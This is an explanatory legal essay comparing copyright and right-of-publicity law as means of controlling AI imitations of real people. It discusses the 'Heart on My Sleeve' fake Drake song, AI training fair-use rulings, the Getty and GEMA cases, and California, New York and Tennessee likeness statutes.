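# Right of publicity or copyright: which law should control AI imitations of real people

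## The two kinds of right and what a model does with a real person

Generative AI models can convincingly imitate a person's voice, face or performance without that person's involvement. Two bodies of law offer some control over these imitations. Copyright gives the owner of a work, such as a song or a film, control over copies of it. Rights in identity give a person control over the use of their own name, face and voice. In the United States the main identity right is the right of publicity, a matter of state law; many other countries have a wider personality right. Lawmakers, record labels, performers and developers disagree about which of the two should govern AI imitations, and the usual example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a song from April 2023.

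### What the song copied

An anonymous TikTok user, Ghostwriter977, wrote and produced the song with AI vocals that sound like Drake and The Weeknd. The Los Angeles Times, in *Fake AI-generated Drake/the Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023), described a four-note piano loop under a fake Drake who mentions Justin Bieber and 21 Savage, followed by vocals from a model trained to sound like The Weeknd. Neither singer knew about the song before it came out, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By the time the official uploads disappeared on April 17, the song had more than 15 million views on TikTok and 625,000 plays on Spotify, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI ‘fake Drake’ track deleted on Spotify, YouTube, TikTok*.

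A common way to make such a vocal is voice conversion. The maker collects recordings of the singer, removes the instruments and trains a model on the remaining voice. The model learns to separate the content of a vocal line (its words, pitch and timing) from the timbre of the voice. Somebody then sings a guide track, and the model keeps its content but renders it in the target singer's timbre. The singer's recordings are used to train the model, but the finished vocal need not contain any part of them.

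This matters in law because copyright restricts copying. Ghostwriter977 wrote the melody, lyrics and beat of "Heart on My Sleeve", and the track did not reproduce any song owned by Universal Music Group, the label group behind both singers. It imitated the singers' voices, but copyright does not protect a voice by itself.

One possible exception was the track's opening, which has the spoken tag of the producer Metro Boomin, a well-known recorded line in the voice of the rapper Future, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music, Deezer, TIDAL pull down viral AI ‘fake Drake’*. Universal regarded the tag as an unauthorized sample. The Verge, in *AI Drake just set an impossible legal trap for Google* (2023), reported that the label's notice to YouTube was based only on the tag, and could not determine whether the tag was a real sample or AI-generated. YouTube said only that it had received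 a valid copyright notification for "a sample included in the video". Universal then had to go after re-uploads one URL at a time because it could not use YouTube's automated matching system, which works from material the claimant owns.

Universal got one of the most-played AI imitations off YouTube by pointing to the tag, a few seconds of audio that had nothing to do with Drake's voice or The Weeknd's. Without it, Universal would have had to make the much broader argument that training on its catalogue was unlawful copying and that every song the model then produced was an unauthorized derivative work (a new work based on an older one). The Verge pointed out that Google could hardly accept that argument at YouTube while defending its own training on scraped data as lawful.

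The singers themselves had a different possible claim, under the right of publicity. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who tracks publicity law state by state, told the U.S. Copyright Office that uses like this one give rise to "straightforward lawsuits" under that right, jurisdiction permitting. Ghostwriter977 had also put the singers' names, which the right of publicity protects and copyright does not, on the YouTube, SoundCloud and TikTok uploads, though not in the Spotify listing. A 2023 memo from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age*, credits the right of publicity with helping to get the song removed, but YouTube's own account mentions only copyright.

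### The rights and who holds them

Under the U.S. Code, copyright covers "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". "Original" means that the author made the work independently and with at least a little creativity, and "fixed" means that it exists in some lasting form, such as a file or a canvas. Only the owner may copy, adapt, or distribute the work, or perform or show it in public, according to *Copyright basics* from the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office. Anyone who does any of this without permission infringes, unless a defense such as fair use applies. Copyright protects the particular expression but not the underlying idea, so nobody can own a genre or a way of rapping.

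The person who creates a work is its first copyright owner, but according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, a company can own a work made for hire from the start. A recorded song usually carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. The author of the recording can be the performer, the record producer, both, or another entity if the work was made for hire, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Musical Works, Sound Recordings & Copyright* (2020). The person a work depicts may own no copyright in it, as with a portrait, where the copyright normally belongs to the photographer rather than the sitter.

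Neighboring rights are related to copyright but protect parties other than authors. *Collective management of copyright and related rights*, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists the holders as performers, producers of sound recordings, and broadcasters. According to WIPO's *Performers' Rights*, performers first gained international recognition of such rights in the Rome Convention of 1961. US law mostly does not use this category and protects sound recordings under copyright. A performer's neighboring right covers a performance the performer actually gave, so it is hard to apply to an AI imitation, such as a synthetic Drake singing a song that Drake never sang.

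The right of publicity protects a person rather than a work. It lets people stop unauthorized, usually commercial, use of their name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant used the claimant's identity without consent and to the defendant's own advantage, and that this caused an injury. None of these elements requires copying a work. A majority of states recognize the right, but its scope varies considerably, and the U.S. Copyright Office lists some states, including Alaska and Kansas, that have no such right in statute or case law.

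The right of publicity began in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had contracts with baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs in selling gum, and its rival Topps used the players' photographs anyway. Topps argued that a player had only a right of privacy, a personal protection against hurt feelings, and so could give Haelan no more than a promise not to sue. In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument and allowed Haelan's claim. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that, apart from privacy, a man has "a right in the publicity value of his photograph" and can grant it exclusively to somebody else, since famous people would usually earn nothing from their pictures if they could not exclude other advertisers. The legal scholar Dustin Marlan treats the opinion as the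 first statement of publicity as a transferable intellectual property right. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the right in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). An Ohio television station had filmed the whole fifteen-second act of Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, after he asked its reporter not to, and had shown it on the late news. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech did not protect the station, just as it would not protect the unauthorized broadcast of a copyrighted play. The majority also borrowed copyright's usual justification, that protection gives a performer a reason to invest in an act the public wants to see. The Court did not consider imitations, because the station had shown Zacchini's real act.

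A personality right overlaps with much of the right of publicity but has a different basis. It protects a person's control over their image, voice and name as part of their dignity and autonomy, whether or not these have a market price. An unknown teenager can therefore have as good a claim as a film star, and the harm need not be commercial. The closest American right is the right of privacy, which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in 1890 as a right "to be let alone". Judge Frank's opinion separated the financial interest from the interest in one's feelings. Countries with a personality right have tended to keep the two closer together, which affects what a person can sell.

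### Four points at which law can act

Before a fake recording reaches the public, someone has to gather training data, build a model or tool, generate an output and publish it. The law can regulate any of these steps, but copyright and the right of publicity do not apply equally to each.

Copyright applies most directly to the training data, because developers copy recordings, films or photographs to build a training set, and copyright owners control copying. In April 2023, Universal called training on its artists' music a violation of copyright law. Developers answer that the copying is fair use, the US defense that permits some unlicensed uses. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Identity rights are much weaker here. A voice in a dataset has not yet been presented to the public, and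 it is not obvious that collecting it counts as using the singer's identity. According to Quinn Emanuel, when artists brought publicity claims against the makers of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, the companies argued that indiscriminate crawling of the web is not a "knowing use" of anyone in particular.

Under both frameworks, the question for a model or tool is whether the company that supplies it is liable for what its customers make. An early right of publicity case concerned Reface, a phone app that lets users swap their own faces into clips of well-known people. Kyland Young, who had appeared on the television show *Big Brother*, sued the developer over pictures of himself in the app's catalogue. He argued that the free version's watermarked images served as advertisements for the paid one. In September 2023 a federal district court refused to dismiss the case, reasoning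 that federal copyright law did not displace Young's state claim because he objected to the use of his likeness, not to who controlled the images. The developer appealed. Because Young's theory relied on the app's catalogue and watermarked images, a claimant would have less to cite against a general-purpose voice model that comes with no catalogue of celebrities.

The frameworks differ most sharply in how they treat the output. In a copyright case, a court compares the output with a particular earlier work and looks for shared protected expression, while in an identity case it asks whether people would recognize the person. "Heart on My Sleeve" passes the copyright test apart from its producer tag, and US law expressly leaves sound-alike recordings outside the copyright in the original recording. The song is vulnerable on the identity test because listeners would immediately recognize the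 imitation of Drake's voice. Conversely, if a user puts a stranger's face onto an actor in an existing film, the film's owner, usually a studio, may well have a copyright claim for the alteration.

When an imitation is published, copyright offers a working procedure that identity rights in the United States mostly lack. Under notice and takedown, which copyright owners use every day, a host such as YouTube avoids liability by removing material after a proper complaint. US federal law has no comparable procedure for a fake voice in a song. This largely explains why Universal based its complaint on the producer tag, since the quickest remedy available required a copyright claim. Publicity law does cover publication, and many state statutes cover little else, because they require an advertisement or some other commercial use. A person who posts a cruel imitation and earns nothing from it may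 fall outside them.

Suppose a developer licenses a label's entire catalogue and trains a model that will sing anything in the voice of any artist on the label. If the label owns the recordings and the compositions are also cleared, copyright gives no further grounds for objection, so an artist who wants to refuse must rely on a contract or an identity right. Now suppose another developer takes the same catalogue without permission and builds a tool that makes only drum loops. The label has a serious claim, but the singers have none as singers. Copyright applies mainly to what goes into a model, while identity rights apply mainly to what comes out and where it goes, and they give the claim to the artist rather than the label.

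The two kinds of law also place different burdens on developers. A developer worried about copyright has to license its data or at least keep track of it, while one worried about identity rights has to know whom an output resembles and whether that person agreed, which a list of licensed works won't show. Satire, biography and news all depict real people without asking them, so speech is at stake. Copyright allows for such uses through fair use, but publicity law has no single counterpart. Rothman has counted at least five balancing tests that courts apply when a defendant in a publicity case invokes the First Amendment.

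### The competing answers

The question is which framework better limits what models produce about real people, and how much each would burden developers and speech. There are five competing positions.

Some would rely on copyright, as Universal did in 2023, because they think control over training data and copied works already gives rights holders enough to act on. Others would create a property right in one's own digital replica, a realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would do so, and the U.S. Copyright Office endorsed a new federal law in a report that, as Rothman remarked in *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas* (2024), "isn't really about copyright". Others would rely on personality rights, which courts in Germany, India and elsewhere can apply to a new technology without waiting for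 a new statute. Denmark's government has proposed extending copyright law to cover a person's face and voice. Some would legislate only against specific harms such as fraud or sexual deepfakes. *Voice, Likeness, and Fair Use in the Age of AI*, from the tech-industry policy site Disruptive Competition Project, comes close to this position and proposes liability for people who knowingly deceive with a replica, not for the tools they use.

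## The case for relying on copyright

Film studios, record labels and many authors think courts can control AI developers with existing copyright law. David Singer, the lead lawyer for the studios suing the image generator Midjourney, said his clients wanted the company to stop copying their films and shows and were not trying to close it or stop AI technology, according to Syzov's *Midjourney* (2026). On this view, a developer who copies a film to build a product is in the same position as anyone else who copies a film, and the law needs enforcement more than additions.

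### What copyright offers a claimant

Copyright is federal law, so an owner has the same claim in every state. More than 180 countries belong to the Berne Convention, and each has to protect works from the others without requiring registration. No treaty does the same for the right of publicity. Copyright also doesn't depend on fame. Some US courts expect publicity claimants to prove that their identity had commercial value, but an unknown wedding photographer has the same rights in a picture as Disney has in a film.

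Copyright also applies during training, before the model imitates anyone. Universal found and reported re-uploads of "Heart on My Sleeve" one by one, which a label that wins at the training stage does not have to do with each fake song.

Statutory damages, which a claimant can recover without proving any loss, make these claims dangerous for developers. The U.S. Code sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know. The total depends on the number of works rather than the number of copies, so it grows with the size of the training set. In September 2026, labels belonging to Universal and Sony sued Suno, a service that generates songs from text prompts, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against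 Suno* (2026). Damages for that many works would be about $45 million at the ordinary minimum and about $9 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. Both figures could be lower because courts disagree on whether the tracks of one album count as one work or several. An owner who registers too late, generally after the infringement began, cannot claim statutory damages.

### The training claim

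The training claim concerns copies that the public never sees. A developer first downloads books, images or recordings to its servers. Engineers make more copies as they clean the files, remove duplicates and convert them into a form the model can process, such as tokens (short pieces of text) for books or numerical encodings of sound for recordings. During training, computers repeatedly load these versions and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it predicts them better.

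The claim requires the owner to prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying by the developer, but not that any output resembles the work. Developers often admit the copying. In October 2026 Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had downloaded training audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno pleaded fair use, a defense that the developer has the burden of proving.

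*Bartz v. Anthropic* gave developers their first big win on the question, but it also cost Anthropic more than any other such case has cost a developer. Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The company had bought and scanned print books, and had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a new purpose, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books. He held that scanning purchased books was also fair use, but building a library from pirated copies was not. The authors had complained that Claude would flood the market with competing books, and Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would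 have the same effect.

Anthropic settled before a trial on the pirated copies. AP (2026) reported that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026, which pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that owners had claimed about 91% of those books. She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), which called the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case. The payment per book is about four times the statutory minimum. The class was much smaller than the pirated library partly because it included only books whose owners had registered them in time.

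The settlement shows that copyright can hurt a developer, as rights holders say, but Anthropic's legal exposure came from how it got the books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought and scanned one copy of every book would owe the authors nothing more and would not need their permission.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also found for the developer, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but disagreed with Alsup about the law. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In tests, Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words from any of the books. Chhabria did not count lost licensing fees for training as a harm, since doing so would assume that the owner is entitled to them. He thought the authors had neglected their best argument, market dilution. A model trained on thousands of novels can help people produce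 so many new ones that readers buy fewer of the originals, even if none of the new novels copies an old one. Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one for that reason, and wrote that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution. The decision bound only those thirteen authors, and it left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

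The disagreement between the two judges matters more for music than for books. Under Alsup's view, a label has to show that a song generator copies or replaces particular recordings, while under Chhabria's it can point to the number of new songs and to the listeners and advertisers who choose them over its catalogue.

The copyright owner won *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the only one of the three rulings that an appeals court has reviewed on fair use. Ross, a startup, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, taking many of their legal questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that editors place above a judicial opinion. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. His ruling was the first by a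 US court on fair use and AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed this on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it directly. The court also noted that Ross's tool was not generative, since it returned passages from judicial opinions and wrote nothing new.

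Both sides immediately began to argue over how far the Third Circuit's ruling reaches. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the same ruling as bad for fair use, so authors are not united on this. Copyright lawyers expect the pending generative AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot developer can say that it does not compete with any one novelist in the way Ross competed with Westlaw. The developer of a song generator has a harder time saying this, because it sells songs to people who might otherwise have bought other songs.

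The labels' suits will test that argument. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and its rival Udio in New York in June 2024. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a fair-use ruling in summer 2026, but on October 30 Suno was still waiting for one. It asked the court to pause the labels' second suit, over 60,202 recordings, until the judge decided fair use in the original case, which covers about 560, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In New York, Sony filed a second action in July over thousands more recordings after the court refused to let it expand the first, as Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported. Suno's use of audio from YouTube may matter as much as its training on the music, since Alsup treated the source of the copies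 and the training as separate questions.

### The output claim

The output claim concerns what the model produces. The copyright owner first has to show that the output derives from the work and does not resemble it by chance, usually by proving that the defendant had access to the work. Access is easy to prove if the work was in the training set. The owner then has to show that the output is substantially similar to the expression that copyright protects.

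Disney and Universal had good facts for this claim when they sued Midjourney in June 2025. In their complaint, they called the service "a bottomless pit of plagiarism" and set its images of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson beside the originals. US courts protect sufficiently distinctive characters independently of any particular film, so the studios did not have to match each output to a frame. They also argued that Midjourney already blocked violence and nudity and could block their characters in a similar way. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit a few months later over characters including Superman and Batman, and the court has joined the cases.

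Midjourney answers that training on such images is fair use. It has also demanded records of how the studios use generative AI themselves, arguing that an industry that trains its own tools on unlicensed work can't complain when others do. The judge limited that demand to AI used for videos and images that reach consumers, and Midjourney asked the court to lift the limit. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a magistrate judge approved a protocol on September 29, 2026 that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. Such access is an advantage of copyright litigation, because a singer or actor who suspects that a model learned from their performances usually can't inspect the training set.

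Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

The Midjourney case is less relevant to real people than its famous faces might imply. Disney can sue over Bart Simpson's face because somebody drew it. Copyright doesn't protect Drake's own face, and a convincing new picture of him need not resemble any one photograph closely enough to infringe.

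The rule on sound-alike recordings also limits the labels' claims. They have no claim in a recording when a Suno song only imitates it, although the song may infringe the composition if it repeats the melody or lyrics. The labels' 2024 complaints therefore used outputs that closely resembled famous songs mainly as evidence that the recordings had been in the training data.

European law may be moving toward broader copyright claims over AI output. In November 2026 an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives responses that infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

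### Whether the model itself contains copies

Copyright owners would gain a great deal if courts accepted that a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Copyright is territorial, so a developer can train a model in a country with permissive law and then offer it everywhere. If the model is itself a copy, anyone who distributes it in Britain or Germany may infringe copyright there, wherever the training happened. Two courts considered this question in the same month and reached opposite conclusions.

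On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London ruled on the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had originally sued over both training and outputs. By the trial, it accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and had dropped both claims, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Under UK law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

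The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" could be intangible, such as a set of model weights, but rejected the claim because an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains that training on Getty's photographs changed the weights, but they held only learned patterns and features and never the pictures' visual information. Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025 and argues that the law does not require the article to hold an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). It took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal can't settle whether training inside the UK is lawful, because Getty dropped that part of its case.

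A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which simple prompts made OpenAI's chatbot produce, mostly word for word. The court reasoned that the texts were too long and too exact for coincidence, so the model must have memorized them. It held that fixing lyrics in a model's weights is reproduction even though the weights express them only as probabilities. It also found that the European exception for copying to analyze text and data did not cover a lasting copy inside the model. OpenAI has appealed.

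GEMA won again in the same court in July 2026, against Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted that it had used "Forever Young" during development. The court barred Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without consent and ordered it to disclose the related profits, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must also pay damages, though the court has not yet set the amount. This judgment isn't final either.

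The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. Models memorize some works, especially those that appear many times in the training data, and learn only general features from most others. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics almost intact, while the London court had no evidence that the model in its case stored any of Getty's pictures. But neither ruling helps much with imitations of people, because a model can sing in a performer's voice without having memorized any songs. As developers get better at preventing memorization, the copyright owner's claim weakens, but the imitation of the voice can stay just as good.

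### How copyright might protect people indirectly

Most supporters of this approach accept that copyright does not cover a voice or a face as such, but argue that it protects people indirectly, through the companies that own their performances. A general song generator needs an enormous amount of recorded music, and a few companies own most of the commercially valuable recordings. If unlicensed training is infringement, the developer has to negotiate with those companies. Labels have contracts with their artists and need to keep their stars, and studios have to bargain with actors' unions, so both have reasons to insist on limits before licensing their catalogues. The licenses can specify whose voice or likeness the model may imitate.

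There is some evidence that lawsuits lead to licenses. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Suno has since begun to train on licensed music (Boisvert, 2026, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*). Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two agreed to build a licensed service. However, Universal and Sony allege that Suno's newer v6 models still learned indirectly from unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). If they are right, a license with one label does not stop a developer from using other labels' music.

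The argument also depends on how the fair-use cases end. Developers sign licenses partly because they might lose in court, and a clear win for Suno would remove much of the reason to pay. Even a clear loss would do little to stop hobbyists. Many already train voice-conversion models at home on a small set of one singer's recordings, and no label can negotiate with all of them.

Copyright owners might not use their bargaining power to benefit performers. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements, Tech Times reported. The suit does not prove that the labels have withheld anything they owe, but it shows that musicians do not assume they will benefit from a label's settlement.

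A direct objection to relying on copyright is that the person imitated often owns none of the works involved. Hollywood actors have normally agreed that the studio owns their filmed performances, and session singers usually sign away their recordings. Ordinary people own the selfies they take but hardly ever register them, so they usually cannot claim statutory damages, and the losses they could prove would rarely cover a lawyer's fees. Even owning the recording may not be enough, since the federal judge in *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) refused to treat synthetic clones of an actor's voice as copies of the actor's recordings.

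Some musicians no longer rely on the labels' claims. In 2026 the singer Jason Isbell and several others brought a proposed class action accusing Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Their complaint would still make sense if Suno had licensed every recording it used, as would an actor's complaint against a studio that trained a model on its own films.

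## The case for likeness rights: US state statutes

The complaint that Jason Isbell and other musicians filed against Suno in August 2026 relies on the publicity laws of fourteen states and Puerto Rico. Performers and their unions think such laws suit AI imitation better than copyright does. Someone who clones a singer's voice wants what makes listeners recognize her, and uses the recordings only to get it. On this view, the imitator harms her by taking her identity, so she should hold the claim no matter who owns the recordings or footage.

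Ownership matters because the company that owns the footage may also be making the imitation. An actor can't sue a studio for copying its own film, but she may be able to sue it for using her face. The actress Q'orianka Kilcher made such a claim against Disney and the director James Cameron, accusing them of using her face to design the main character of *Avatar*. A California federal judge dismissed her suit in September 2026 but let her amend it, according to Law360's *Disney, Cameron Beat Actress' 'Avatar' Likeness Suit, For Now*.

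SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has argued for likeness rights in state legislatures and backed California's AB 2602, which restricts contracts that sign away a performer's digital replica. Its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said at the time that licensing of voices and likenesses needs strong guardrails, according to Fenwick's *California's New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness*. The argument for likeness rights also applies to performers who aren't famous, such as a session singer who has sold all her recordings but still has her voice.

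### What a living person has to prove

Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, a claimant must show that somebody knowingly used their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without prior consent, either on products or to advertise or sell something. The claimant doesn't have to be famous. A photograph counts if a viewer could reasonably identify the person in it with the naked eye, but someone who appears only as one face in a crowd has no claim.

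The requirement that a defendant act "knowingly" is hard to apply to AI developers. Kyland Young, a reality-show contestant, sued the face-swapping app Reface. According to Quinn Emanuel, he met the requirement at the first stage of his case by alleging that the developer had programmed the app to collect and index clips of him. A developer that trains on millions of unlabeled photographs has a stronger argument that it did not knowingly use any particular person's likeness.

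A successful claimant gets $750 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, plus the defendant's profits from using their likeness. To establish those profits, the claimant only has to prove gross revenue, and the defendant has to prove any expenses. The court can add punitive damages. The claimant doesn't have to register their likeness first, whereas a copyright owner has to register a work to get statutory damages. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so a lawyer may accept a small case otherwise not worth taking. However, a claimant who loses can owe far more than $750.

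California strengthened its right of publicity statute in October 2025. Since January 2026, a defendant has had two business days to comply with a court order to remove material. Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) describes the amendment as also extending liability to digital replicas, but the amended section doesn't mention them. A separate bill, SB 11, would have specified that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

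The omission probably matters little for faces, because a realistic AI picture of someone is a likeness in the ordinary sense of the word. It matters more for voices. When Bette Midler sued Ford over a hired sound-alike, the appeals court held that the statute covered only her own voice, but allowed her claim under California's common law, which judges make through their decisions. People with AI voice claims in California may need the common law too. One such claimant, former NPR host David Greene, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. In October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint stated no valid claim (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

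New York's law dates from 1903 and still treats the use of a person's likeness as a matter of privacy. Section 50 of the New York Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue for an injunction and damages, and a jury can add exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, if the use was knowing. Ordinary damages are therefore available even when the defendant made an honest mistake, and oral consent is not a defense. New York sets no minimum award, so a person with no provable loss may win very little. The state also has no common-law right of publicity, according to Jennifer Rothman's website, the Right of Publicity Roadmap.

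In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the copyright argument about cloned voices failed, but the court allowed two voice actors, neither of them a celebrity, to pursue claims under New York's Civil Rights Law. This is good evidence for the performers' position, though a performer can sign the claim away. According to a summary by Leagle, a New York court rejected a musician's section 51 claim in 2012 because his contract gave the record company perpetual control of his recordings and the performances in them.

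### The rules for the dead

California, New York and Tennessee treat a dead person's identity as property that heirs can inherit and sell, but on different terms.

| | California, section 3344.1 | New York, section 50-f | Tennessee, ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it | The same, if they were domiciled in New York at death | Everyone |
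| Duration after death | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use |
| Minimum award | $750, or $10,000 for a replica in a film or recording | $2,000 | None |
| Registration by heirs | Before they can recover damages | Before they have any claim | None |

Until recently, an estate in California could stop a company from printing a dead actor's face on a mug but could not stop a studio from using a replica of the actor in a new film, because section 3344.1 exempted films, songs and other expressive works. Since January 2025, under AB 1836, anyone who makes or distributes a film or sound recording containing an unauthorized digital replica of a dead personality owes the estate at least $10,000. The replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person, and it must show a performance the person never gave or one whose fundamental character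 has been altered. Remixing and remastering with the copyright holder's permission don't count. News, satire and biography remain exempt, except biographical works that create the false impression that the person took part in the recording.

New York made a similar change. As first enacted, section 50-f let a producer avoid liability for a replica by putting a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). The legislature rewrote the clause in December 2025 without that exception. A producer is now liable for using a replica of a dead performer in a film, a recording or a live musical performance if the producer knew that it was a replica and that the rights holder had not agreed. This claim covers only people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living.

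The New York law also applies only to people who died on or after May 29, 2021, the day it took effect, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa pointed out in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. This limit appears in a part of the act that was never codified. The law would therefore not cover David Bowie, who died at home in New York in 2016.

These changes leave the dead better protected against replicas than the living in both states. A California producer who puts an unauthorized replica of a dead actor in a drama owes at least $10,000, while section 3344 gives a living actor no claim unless the producer used the replica on a product or to sell something. Living actors, unlike dead ones, can refuse a contract or strike, but that doesn't help someone whose replica appears in a stranger's film. The new claims for the dead may also be weaker than they look, because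 both statutes contain a clause that limits liability to acts within the state and describes those acts as uses on products or in advertising and selling. A studio could argue that putting a replica in a drama is neither kind of use.

### What Tennessee added

Tennessee's 1984 statute, which the legislature passed largely to protect Elvis Presley's estate, covered a person's name, photograph and likeness but not their voice. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, added voice from July 1, 2024. The act, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), defines a voice as any sound that listeners can readily link to one person, whether real or imitated. A claimant in Tennessee can therefore sue over a sound-alike under the statute, without relying on the common law as Midler had to.

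The act also drops the requirement of a commercial purpose for some claims. A person is liable for publishing, performing or distributing somebody's voice or likeness while knowing that the individual had not authorized it, whether or not the publisher was advertising anything. Anyone who posted "Heart on My Sleeve" in Tennessee today, knowing that Drake had not agreed, would fit the description. (Another clause covers suppliers of tools made mainly to imitate a particular person.)

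A drafting oddity may deny faces the same protection. The legislature kept the old definition of "likeness", and the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes to the earlier law, shows that the word still means the use of an individual's image "for commercial purposes". So a Tennessee teenager may have a claim over a fake recording of her voice that a classmate posted as a joke, but not over a fake picture of her posted for the same reason. She could try to rely on the definition of "photograph", which has no such limit.

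The act lets a record company bring an artist's claim if it has an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings. The Right of Publicity Roadmap explains that the company can sue even if it doesn't hold the artist's publicity rights. California's statute on dead people's likenesses has a similar clause. With such a claim, Universal could have sued over the imitated voice itself in 2023, without needing the producer's tag. This helps artists who can't afford a lawsuit, but the act doesn't require the label to ask the artist first.

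The remedies favor people who can show financial losses. A Tennessee claimant can recover actual damages and the defendant's profits, and a court can order infringing material seized and destroyed. Violating the act is also a misdemeanor. But the act sets no minimum award, and only members of the armed forces can recover legal fees and triple damages. The teenager could probably get a court order but not much money, and she would have to pay her own lawyer.

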